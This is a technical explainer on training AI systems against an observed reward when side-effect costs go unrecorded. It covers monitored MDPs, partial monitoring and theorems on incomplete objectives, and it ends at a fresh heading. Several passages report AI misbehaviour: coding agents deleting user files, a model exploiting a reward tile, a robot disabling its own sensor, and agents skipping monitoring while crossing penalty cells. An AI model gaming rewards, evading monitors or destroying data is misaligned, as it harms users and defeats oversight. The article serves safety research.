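# Training AI systems on a visible reward when the cost of side effects is never observed

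## The problem: a reward that is seen and a cost that is not

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Engineers use it, or similar methods, to train recommendation feeds, advertising systems, robots and the language-model agents that write software. The score usually comes from something easy to record, such as clicks, revenue or the number of tests a program passes. The actions can also do harm that nobody records, such as lost sleep or a deleted file. Training then raises the score without accounting for the harm, because the data don't include it.

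### Reward, policy and the missing term

The standard mathematical description of this kind of learning is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents it as an exchange between an agent (the learner) and its environment (everything outside the learner). At each step, the agent receives a state, a description of the present situation, and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a available in each state s.

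One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can earns 1 point, and a flat battery, after which somebody has to rescue the robot, loses 3. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

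G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The chapter mentions that a designer might also subtract reward when the robot bumps into things or somebody yells at it. If the designer leaves out these penalties, a robot that scatters the chairs gets the same reward as a careful one that finds the same number of cans.

Write R for the observed reward, C for the hidden cost and U for the true objective, the quantity the designer would want to maximise. Then

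U = R − C.

The logs always record R but never C. Subtracting C from R also assumes that the two share a unit, which is a strong assumption. Points for cans and annoyance among office workers are measured differently, so somebody has to decide how many points to subtract for a given amount of annoyance.

Suppose a company can show its users one of three feeds. Feed A is the present one.

| Feed | Observed reward | Hidden cost | True value |
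|---|---|---|---|
| A (present) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The company's data include only the rewards, so training picks feed C. The dashboard shows a gain of 5 over the present feed, while the true value has fallen by 4. Staying with feed A would avoid that loss but miss the extra point of true value that feed B offers. To find feed B, the company needs to know only that B's cost is less than 2 points above A's and that C's cost is more than 3 points above B's, not the exact costs.

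More reward data will not reveal the cost. A second company could have feeds that earn the same rewards, but with a harmless feed C. The two companies' logs would be identical, so any training method that uses only the logs would make the same choice for both. Yet feed C is the best choice for the second company, with a true value of 15, and the worst for the first. Telling the two companies apart requires a measurement or an assumption from outside the reward data.

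### The box, the vase and the hidden performance function

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so a system that maximises it may do major damage for a tiny gain on the task.

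Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of negative side effects. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require. They expected such changes to be bad on average because the present state of a room or a city partly reflects what people want, and a random disturbance moves it away from that. This reasoning motivates impact penalties, which deduct reward for any change, whether or not it is harmful. Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, so there is no reason to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

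Side effects and hidden costs overlap, but a side effect can be harmless, and a hidden cost can arise from the task itself. For example, a viewer may lose two hours of sleep to a video feed that is rewarded for watch time, and the feed is rewarded for those same two hours. A rule against unnecessary changes would not obviously prevent this.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned such stories into small programs that anyone can run. Each is a grid with two scoring rules. The agent observes the reward function R but not the performance function R*, which scores what the designers actually want. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same and the difficulty lies in changed or hostile conditions.

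In the side-effects grid, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, and a box blocks the short path. Pushing the box down traps it in a corner for good. Pushing it right takes longer but leaves it movable. The visible reward R ignores where the box ends up, while the performance function R* deducts 5 points from R for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), which tests language models on versions of such grids, reports that the short path earns R = 45 and R* = 35, while the detour earns 43 on both. An agent trained on R therefore takes the short path, which saves two steps but incurs the 10-point deduction in R*. R* plays the part of the true objective U, and the hidden cost is R − R*.

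The performance function also counts the benefit of finishing the task. An agent that does nothing is safe in these grids, but it can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. By the same measure, shutting down all three feeds would be worth 0, less than even feed C is worth.

The gridworlds simplify an important part of the practical problem, because their designers wrote the penalty of 10 themselves. Leike and colleagues say that in a real application R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and neither the agent nor the designer has access to it.

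### Why a cost goes unseen

Some costs could be observed, but nobody records them. For example, one task in *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for the maintainability of AI-written code, requires a coding agent to extend a small addition function to more types of number. Of 23 agent configurations, 17 wrote a separate copy-pasted definition for each type. Their code passed every unit test because the tests check the sums, not the structure of the code. A second automatic check measures the structure.

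According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's Codex coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI added a simulated user to the training who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them. The reward then accounted for one side effect it had previously missed. Five months later, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that a later model, GPT-5.6, had unexpectedly deleted files. This most often happened when the model had full access and no sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can touch), tried to redefine the user's home directory as a temporary one, and deleted the real one by mistake. Rewarding a model for preserving a user's edits does not cover every way it can lose files.

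Other costs arrive too late. In an ad auction, software chooses which advertisement to show, typically by multiplying the advertiser's bid per click by the predicted chance of a click. The system records the revenue within seconds. If the advertisement sells a loan that the borrower cannot repay, the harm appears months later, long after the system has learned from the click. The formula for the return makes this worse because it leaves out rewards and costs that fall after an episode ends, and discounting shrinks those that come late within it. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 9 that arrives 20 steps later counts for about 1.1.

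Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured a delayed side effect of this sort. They took 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects and had agents do each later task twice, once building on the human developers' earlier changes and once on the agents' own. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own changes. Most of this drop came from inherited code that already failed the tests of earlier tasks. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all of those tests and had not already solved the next task (a difference of +2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1).

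Much of this later harm therefore has an early sign, which a team would see at once if it had the old tests and reran them after every change. But for 108 of the 300 tasks, Pan and colleagues had to write the tests themselves because the original change came with none that could distinguish a correct solution from the old code. Their result also casts some doubt on how much the copy-pasted functions matter. Untidy code that passes its tests may cause the next agent little trouble, although a history of three tasks is short and the study did not look at human maintainers.

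A cost can also fall on people who are not in the data. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a driverless car that speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians. If the objective is to minimise travel time, driving fast through the puddles is optimal. The passengers stay dry and may well rate the ride five stars. The company could survey its customers for years without learning of the problem, because the pedestrians are not its customers. Better cameras would not be enough to solve this. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as harmful. A robot may detect the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that anyone minds.

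Some costs cannot be measured with any available instrument. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that the effects of recommender systems on health and cognitive ability may not be immediate. For example, a feed might slightly shorten the attention span of everyone in a country where everyone grows up with it. Researchers could test attention, but they would have no comparable group without the feed, and schools, other apps and much else would also affect the scores. They might still argue about how large the effect could be, but they could not determine it from any data set, however much the company was willing to pay.

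One feed can have all these kinds of cost at once, so we have to ask separately why each one is missing. If a cost is missing because nobody records it, we need a new database column, but if nobody can measure it, we have to reason about what it might be.

### Noise, blind spots and reward hacking

Three other problems look similar in practice but need different remedies. One is a noisy reward, where each recorded number is the true reward plus a random error that averages out to zero. Averaging over n users shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n, so an error of 5 points per user becomes 0.05 points over 10,000 users. Averaging does not shrink a missing cost. With more users, the average for feed C settles closer to 15, although the true value is 6, so a bigger trial only makes the company more confident in the wrong choice. Gallego found that agents coped fairly well with false danger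 warnings. When half of all harmless steps set one off, the agents' score on the hidden performance function fell by 15% on average, though by 59% in the worst grid. Every dangerous step in that experiment still set off a warning, which gave the agents a signal to learn from that a hidden cost does not provide.

An unobserved state is a part of its situation that the agent cannot see. If the can-collecting robot's battery gauge breaks, the robot can no longer see its charge. Its reward is still complete, because it loses 3 points each time the battery dies, so it can learn to estimate the charge from how long it has been searching. In the vase example, the robot may see the vase and the pieces on the floor perfectly, but its reward leaves out the cost of breaking the vase, so a better sensor would change nothing.

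People most often confuse hidden cost with reward hacking, which is the exploitation of a faulty reward. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and therefore disables its own vision. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, in a gridworld boat race, stepped on and off a single reward tile without going round the course. In both cases the system collects reward for something other than doing the job, so the fault is in R as a measure of the task. In the box example, the box does reach the other side of the room, and the vase would still break even if R measured box-moving perfectly. The two problems are not always easy to separate. When a feed wins clicks with misleading headlines, the clicks overstate how much readers value it, which is a fault in R, and the feed also wastes their time, which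 belongs in C.

Amodei and colleagues treat scalable oversight as a separate problem, in which the designer can evaluate the true objective, but doing so takes too many resources to do often. For example, a cleaning robot might have to ask everyone in the office whether it had thrown away something of theirs. A cost of this kind is hidden most of the time but can be measured with effort, which is much better than having no measurement at all.

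### The order of work

Anyone building or judging such a system should first find out which of the suspected costs could be observed, and how soon. An hour of checking may show that another department already records the missing number.

The next step is to estimate how large the cost could be. If the company could establish that no feed has a cost to users of more than 2 points, feed C would be the right choice without further measurement, since it would be worth at least 13 and feed B at most 12. If the cost could be large enough to change the decision, the builder has to choose a substitute for it, such as a survey answer or a cautious assumption about the worst case. The evaluator then tests the system on cases where the evaluator knows the cost but the training signal leaves it out.

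## Finding out which costs could ever be observed

More records of clicks and watch time will not reveal a hidden cost, as the example of the two companies with identical logs showed. Both the reason and the kind of data that would help follow from a short argument about probabilities.

### Two worlds with the same data

A log is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its probability is the product, over all steps, of the probability π(a|s) that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment responds with that next state and reward. Neither probability depends on the hidden cost C, so if two worlds differ only in C, any given policy produces each possible log with the same probability in both.

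This applies to learners that experiment as well as those that study old logs. A learner could try new feeds on random users for years, but any pattern of clicks would be equally likely in either world, so the learner would be equally likely to settle on any given policy. If no policy is best in both worlds, the learner cannot reliably choose the best one in both.

A cost can affect the data indirectly. For instance, tired users may close the app early, and the logs would record it. But users may also close the app early because they have seen what they came for, so early departures are evidence of tiredness only if we also assume a link between the two.

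### Monitored Markov decision processes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formally models rewards that exist but are not always visible. Its example is a household robot whose owner praises or scolds it. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. The robot should not conclude that spilling is harmless, or that it can avoid bad outcomes by damaging the sensors that report them.

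The model adds a second process, the monitor, to the usual environment. The monitor has a state (such as whether the owner is at home), actions (such as asking for feedback) and a reward of its own, which is often a small charge for asking. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent sees the states of the environment and the monitor, and chooses an action for each.
2. The environment generates a reward r.
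3. The monitor shows the agent either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved".
4. The agent also receives the monitor's own reward, which it always sees.

The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards, including every r it never sees. A monitor is truthful if it always shows either the real r or nothing.

In one small example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B gives rewards of −10 one way and +2 the other, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C gives −1 and +1, which total 0, so it is the better choice. The agent sees a reward only if it asks to be monitored, and asking carries no penalty. Suppose it counts an unseen reward, written ⊥, as 0. It can then skip monitoring on the −10 move, ask for it on the +2 move, and record a gain of 2 for each round trip between A and B. An untruthful monitor can also mislead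 the agent. If the monitor clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, both round trips appear to total 0.

Parisi and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 3×3 grid with a goal worth 1, penalty cells worth −10 and a charge of 0.2 for each monitored step. In all 100 runs, agents that counted an unobserved reward (⊥) as 0 learned to walk over the penalty cells unmonitored. Agents that skipped updates whenever the reward was not visible learned to ask for monitoring at every step, incurring the charge needlessly. The method that worked kept a table of the average reward seen for each environment state and action, and used it to fill in missing rewards. An agent that had once seen a penalty cell's reward then avoided the cell whether or not the monitor was on. Ordinary training on a visible reward makes the first mistake, because it in effect counts the hidden cost as zero.

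The table method is certain to find an optimal policy if the monitor is truthful, the agent can keep returning to every state, and every reward is visible under some circumstances. If some reward is never visible, more than one world would give the agent the same data with the same probabilities under every policy, so the agent cannot tell these worlds apart. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal in all of these worlds, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, which they call hopeless, the monitor always shows ⊥, so the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards.

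The later paper *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which a problem is solvable only if the set contains a single world. The looser test is more useful for hidden costs. Under the looser test, a company that can cap every feed's cost at 2 points has a solvable problem, even though many worlds remain possible.

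### The worst world, and the choice between LEFT, UP and RIGHT

For an unsolvable problem, both papers fall back on the worst case. The minimax-optimal policy is

π* = arg max over π of [ min over m in the indistinguishable set of the expected return of π in world m ].

The agent scores each policy by its result in the world that is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the best score. The never-visible rewards can take any values within their known range, independently of one another, so a single world is worst for every policy. In that world, each never-visible reward has the lowest possible value, r_min. The agent only has to find the best policy for that world.

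Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between three actions. RIGHT leads to a snake and UP leads to gold bars. LEFT leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. After enough attempts without an observation, the agent treats LEFT as a snake and goes UP.

In one of the paper's experiments, the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1. With these values, LEFT is worth −10 in the worst case, so UP is the minimax-optimal choice. If LEFT is actually the treasure, choosing UP scores 0.9 points less each round, or 900 points less over 1,000 rounds, and the agent never finds out. If LEFT is the snake, choosing UP scores 10.1 points more each round. An agent that maximised its expected score would go LEFT only if it put the chance of treasure above about 92%, and experience could never change its estimate of that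 chance.

The answer also depends heavily on r_min, which has to come from outside the data. If the builder could rule out snakes on the left and show that the worst outcome there was worth 0.2, the same rule would choose LEFT.

### Learning when some rewards never appear

An agent does not know at the start which rewards are never visible. Standard exploration methods handle ignorance with optimism: they add a bonus to the estimated value of any action they have rarely tried. One such method, model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), uses

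estimated reward + β/√N,

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent tries the action, N grows and the bonus shrinks until the estimate is close to the truth.

Hidden rewards break this cycle. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. A purely optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the near one without pressing the button. Because it doesn't see the reward, it keeps its high estimate of the coin's value and takes the near coin every time.

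Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, has three parts:

- Where the agent has seen an environment reward at least once, it uses the average plus a bonus, as before. The count N in the bonus for that reward includes only the visits on which the reward was visible.
- Where it has never seen the reward, it uses r_min. This stops it from chasing a reward that never appears, but it would also put the agent off places where a reward is merely hard to see.
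- In some episodes the agent therefore ignores the task and goes looking for rewards it has never seen. It favours actions that might still reveal one.

The search in the third part needs an estimate of how likely another attempt is to succeed. After n failures, the algorithm uses the highest probability of success that is still plausible, 1 − e^(−b/n), where b is a constant. With b = 3, roughly a 95% confidence level, this probability is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100. The agent has less reason to keep trying as failures accumulate, but it never completely rules out an observation.

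The paper proves a bound on how long this takes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best achievable worst-case value on all but about

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, so a monitor that works one time in 20 makes it 20 times as large as one that always works. Kazemipour and colleagues also show, in a simpler problem without changing states, that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ.

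The formula is too pessimistic to use for planning a project. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion. The agents learned far faster than that, with settings the researchers tuned by hand for each environment.

On 48 small benchmark problems, Monitored MBIE-EB beat the corridor paper's exploration method on 43 and matched it on the other 5. In a separate grid where some cells' rewards were never visible, it learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. It needed about 30% fewer steps when the researchers gave it the monitor's rules in advance. The corridor paper's method kept visiting the cells with unseen rewards because it never revised its random initial estimates of those rewards, although Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic initial estimates would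 eventually have fixed this.

The grid also favoured caution. Its unseen cells really were worth −10, as the algorithm assumed, so avoiding them lost no reward. A grid with treasure in the unseen cells would have shown that caution can also lose reward.

### Extrapolating to places without a monitor

These algorithms keep a table with a separate entry for every state, so they learn nothing about one state from another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the tables with neural networks, which can apply what they learn about some states to others. Their agent waters eight plants in a room. It gains 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but it sees these rewards only in the left half of the room. A network trained on the left half predicts the rewards in the right half.

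The agent watered the plants properly in both halves. The network's average squared error on the unmonitored side was 1.004 times its error on the monitored side, which is practically no difference. Yet the problem is formally unsolvable, because the same data would be equally likely if watering plants on the unmonitored side were harmful. The agent succeeded because the network was designed on the assumption that plants that look alike need the same treatment, which happened to be true.

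That assumption was false in the next experiment, in which Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti, which lose the agent a point when watered, to the unmonitored half only. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though they looked different in its input. The error ratio rose above two billion, presumably in large part because the error on the monitored side was tiny. The ratio therefore exaggerates the failure, but the agent was still watering every type of plant it should have left alone.

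They then tried a more cautious method in a third room, where the monitored half contained both plants and cacti and the unmonitored half also had unfamiliar plants. They trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The agent repeatedly drew 10 of them and improved its policy against the average of the 5 most pessimistic, or against the single most pessimistic one. It watered one unfamiliar type about a fifth as often as an agent without this caution, and familiar plants slightly more often. The method relies on the networks disagreeing about anything unfamiliar, because choosing the most pessimistic ones can't correct a mistake that all of them make.

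Suppose a company measures sleep among adult volunteers and applies the result to all its users. The estimate may work well for other adults, but if none of the volunteers are teenagers, it could miss sleep that teenagers lose.

### When only the cost is hidden

In a monitored Markov decision process, the monitor shows or withholds the whole environment reward, whereas in the problem of hidden cost, the observed reward R is always visible and only C is missing. A builder who gave the company's logs directly to Monitored MBIE-EB would therefore get no protection from it. The logs contain a number at every step and never a ⊥, but they are an untruthful monitor of the true objective U. They show 15 for feed C when the true value is 6, and the algorithm would treat 15 as the true value.

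The builder therefore has to separate the two quantities. R goes directly to the learner, while C goes through a monitor that shows either the real cost or ⊥. The learner then estimates the value of an action as

- average R − average C, where it has seen the cost, and
- average R − C_max, where it has not,

with C_max as the largest cost the builder considers possible. The search for observations now looks for unseen costs, and ρ becomes the smallest non-zero chance of seeing one. Kazemipour and colleagues proved their bound for the original setting, though knowing R should only make the learner's job easier.

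This adaptation has a weakness in one-off choices, where worst-case caution changes the decision only if the builder knows more about the cost of some options than of others. Suppose C_max is 10 and the company has not measured the cost of any feed. The worst-case values are 0 for feed A, 2 for feed B and 5 for feed C, so the cautious learner picks feed C, just as ordinary training does. Subtracting the same number from every option leaves their order unchanged. If the company has measured feed A and found a cost of 0, feed A is worth 10 and wins. The present system, or doing nothing, is often the easiest option to know more about.

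### Partial monitoring

Statisticians and computer scientists had studied hidden outcomes, under the name partial monitoring, for two decades before monitored Markov decision processes appeared. The classic version has no changing states. In each round, the learner picks an action, suffers a loss it may not see, and receives a signal that may or may not contain information about the loss. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always playing the best single action.

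In *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), Lattimore and Szepesvári completed a proof that every such game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes. The class names come from *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011).

| Class | Regret after n rounds grows like | For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √n | 1,000 |
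| Hard | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | n | 1,000,000 |

The line between hard and hopeless is a condition called global observability. It requires that, for any two actions a and b, the learner can work out the difference between their losses from the signals:

loss(a, x) − loss(b, x) = sum over actions c of w(c, signal of c in x), for every outcome x,

where w is some fixed function. Only differences have to be recoverable. A company that could measure how much more sleep feed C costs than feed B would not need to know how much sleep either one costs in total.

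The feeds fail this test. Suppose the company knows that feed B is worth 11, while feed C is worth 15 if harmless and 6 if harmful. Feed C is then either 4 points better than feed B or 5 points worse. But the signals are just the rewards, which are the same in both cases, so no function of them can equal 4 in one case and −5 in the other.

Regret grows with n because the learner gets the same data whether feed C is harmless or harmful. Suppose it shows feed C in a fraction f of the rounds, on average, and feed B in the rest. Since the data are the same, f is the same in both worlds. The average regret per round is 4(1 − f) if feed C is harmless and 5f if it is harmful. The larger of these is smallest when f = 4/9, and the learner then loses about 2.2 points per round in either world, however long it continues.

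Easy games differ from hard ones, roughly, in that the learner can get the information it needs from actions it might want to take anyway. *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2024) analyses a standard game of each kind. In apple tasting, the easy game, a seller can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, which is also the best action if the apple is rotten. In the label-efficient game, the hard one, the learner has to pay an expert for the answer, and paying is never the best action in itself. If the learner buys m answers, it pays an amount proportional to m and is left with an error of about 1/√m, which can add to its loss in each of n rounds. The total, m + n/√m, is smallest when m is about n^(2/3).

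None of these algorithms can learn to play a hopeless game well. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) extends the theory to learners that receive information about each situation before acting, but it assumes global observability, which excludes hopeless games.

### Sorting a real system's harms

We can apply this to a real system by taking one suspected harm at a time and asking which records would differ between a world where the system causes it and a world where it does not. The search should include other departments, other organisations, later dates and people who are not customers.

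| Suspected harm | Record that would differ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes files | A comparison of the disk before and after | Observable |
| An advertisement sells unaffordable loans | The lender's list of defaults, months later | Observable, but late |
| A feed costs users sleep | Sleep diaries or trackers from volunteers | Observable at a price |
| A driverless car splashes pedestrians | Interviews on the pavement | Observable at a price |
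| A feed shortens everyone's attention span | None, without a comparison group | Unobservable |

If the record already exists, the team should link it to the system's actions and check what a blank entry means. A complaints database usually has no row for a user who was harmed but didn't complain, and software that joins it to the activity logs may enter a zero for that user's cost when it should be ⊥.

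If no record exists but someone could create one, the team should write down what the measurement would require and how likely it is to succeed. For example, if one volunteer in 20 returns a usable sleep diary, 1,000 diaries will take about 20,000 requests. Deciding whether to collect the diaries or ask a trusted person what to do is a separate step. The team should also list the users and actions that the measurement would not cover and classify them separately, because a harm that can be observed in adults may be unobservable in children.

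A harm belongs in the last class if no practical measurement would distinguish the two worlds, even when comparing two versions of the system. For these harms, the team needs a justified upper limit on the cost and at least one option whose cost it knows better than the rest. If the team puts a harm in this class because attempts to measure it failed, the classification should stay provisional, since even after 30 failures the chance of success on the next attempt could still be nearly 10%.

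## Judging how much damage an omitted cost can do

A team that cannot measure a harm needs a justified upper bound on how large it could be. That bound depends on whether the system earns more reward by making the harm worse, and on what eventually stops the system from doing so. Economists and AI researchers have built models to distinguish omissions that do almost no damage from those that lead a system to use up nearly everything the reward leaves out.

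### Several things of value and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each is something people value, such as revenue or community well-being. The true objective U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything is better. Three conditions complete the model:

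- The world has a limited budget. A state is feasible only if g(s) ≤ 0, where g is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
- The observed reward R depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those.

The system moves the world through feasible states, by any route, until R approaches its highest feasible value.

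By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a state s*, every attribute missing from R is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose some neglected attribute k is still above its floor at s*. Lowering k by a small amount ε leaves R the same, because R ignores k, but it reduces g and so leaves some of the budget unused. Using that budget to raise a rewarded attribute by a small amount δ gives a feasible state with a higher R, so s* did not have the highest reward.

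This result alone does not show harm, since people may care very little about the neglected attribute. The damage depends on how much they value it and how far it could fall.

### A case with two attributes

Suppose the true utility is U = x + y, feasible states satisfy e^x + e^y ≤ 2, and the observed reward is R = x. Since U = R − C, the hidden cost is C = −y. The best feasible state is (0, 0), where U = 0. A system trained on x alone lowers y so that it can raise x further.

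| y | Highest feasible x | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −2 | 0.62 | −1.38 |
| −5 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −9.31 |

With a floor of −10 on y, the system gains about 0.69 of x and loses 10 of y. Each unit of y lost adds less to x than the one before. The first adds 0.49, while the last eight together add only 0.07. The reward still rises at every step, so optimizing it pushes y all the way to the floor.

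Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much damage an omitted cost can do with an attribute's sensitivity, the extra true value from spending one more unit of budget on it. When x and y are both 0, they have the same sensitivity. When y has fallen to −5, a small amount of budget would add about 300 times as much true value if spent on y as on x.

Theorem 2 gives the general conditions for severe loss. It assumes that for every number u, the set of states with g(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. In other words, any state far enough away in any direction either exceeds the budget or has a true value below u. Then for any u, any reward of the kind described and any neglected attribute k, there is a number B such that if the floor b_k is below B, the true value eventually falls to u or lower and stays there. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u,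 this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete reward.

The two-attribute case meets the compactness condition because the budget keeps x and y below 0.69, so a total of at least u keeps both above u − 0.69. A final value of −5 or worse is guaranteed only if the floor on y is about −5.7 or lower. With a floor of −0.1, the loss would be less than 0.01.

### The recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum. The budget, which represents users' limited attention and screen space, caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward revenue and engagement quality. The feed starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being.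 As the system optimises, the true value rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same eventually happens with any other pair of rewarded attributes.

In the best state, all four attributes are at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the feed starts with the two rewarded attributes, revenue and quality, at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The total can rise to 20 as the four even out, but it ends at 14.1, with the rewarded attributes at about 7.07 and the neglected ones at 0. The loss stops there because the budget squares each value, so −3 uses as much of it as 3 and the system gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero. The model requires a strictly increasing budget function, and this one is not strictly increasing for negative values, so the example illustrates a moderate loss better than the unlimited one in Theorem 2. Its numbers are also invented, and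 only field experiments can show what real feeds do.

### Two remedies and what they require

One remedy is to define the objective over the whole state, so that the system maximises reward while keeping every neglected attribute at its starting value. Any gain in reward is then a gain in true value, provided that the reward correctly weighs the attributes it includes. But this requires holding fixed a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, a difficulty that impact penalties try to avoid. The restriction can also rule out improvements. In the feed example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no budget for more revenue or quality, so the total stays at 16 when 20 is possible.

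The other remedy is to update the reward periodically. In the worst case this also fails, because a system could destroy a huge amount of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain in reward before anyone reacts. The only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which takes from neglected attributes only what it needs to raise the rewarded ones. If the designer rewards the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, any increase in reward near the present state also increases the true value. The designer has to change the reward or stop the system before it leaves that region, so the system must not change the world faster than people can respond.

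In the feed example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. Revenue and quality start with a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being with 0.07, so the designer should reward revenue and quality at first and stop when all four attributes reach a value of 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. At each update, the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed, and the process converges to the best state.

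In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objects that a designer who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need an incomplete reward. A company that cannot measure well-being will not know when well-being has fallen to 5. Updating the reward therefore helps with a hidden cost only if somebody can observe that cost at least occasionally.

### When the harm has a limit

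Neth also shows that Theorem 2's compactness condition excludes a common case, in which the true value U can never fall below some number m. For u = m, the set in the theorem is then the whole region within the budget. That region extends downwards without end, so it is not compact and the theorem does not apply.

Omitting a cost can still be unsafe when the possible harm is limited. Suppose we limit the loss in the two-attribute case by putting utility on a scale from 0 to 1, with U = 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), as Neth does in a similar example. The best feasible state scores 0.5. A system trained on x still pushes y down to −10, where the score is about 0.0001, so almost all the value is lost.

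A floor can also be high enough for reward-only training to help. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below 0, the true value U is x + y, and the reward R is x. The system ends at (4.25, 0) wherever it begins, so the true value falls from 6 to 4.25 if it starts at (3, 3) but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

Neth therefore proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. Some neglected attribute must be above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor must be worse than the present one. By Theorem 1, a system that settles at the highest reward then leaves people worse off than they were. A team can apply the condition to a particular harm by asking, for example, whether any achievable amount of revenue could make up for users sleeping as little as the feed could make them sleep.

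It helps to compare the result with both the present state and the best one. In the earlier example of three feeds, training picked feed C, which was worth 4 points less than the present feed and 5 less than the best one, so finding and using the true objective would be worth up to 5 points. From (2, 2) in Neth's example, training on x gains 0.25 but still falls about 2.4 short of the best state, so there can be good reason to measure the omitted cost even when training improves on the present state.

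These results describe where optimisation ends, not how fast it gets there. If the first two-attribute case started from x = −2 and y = 0, the system could lower y to about −2.7 before people were worse off than at the start. Stopping in time would avoid the loss, but the designer needs some sign that the true value has begun to fall.

### When reward and cost do not compete

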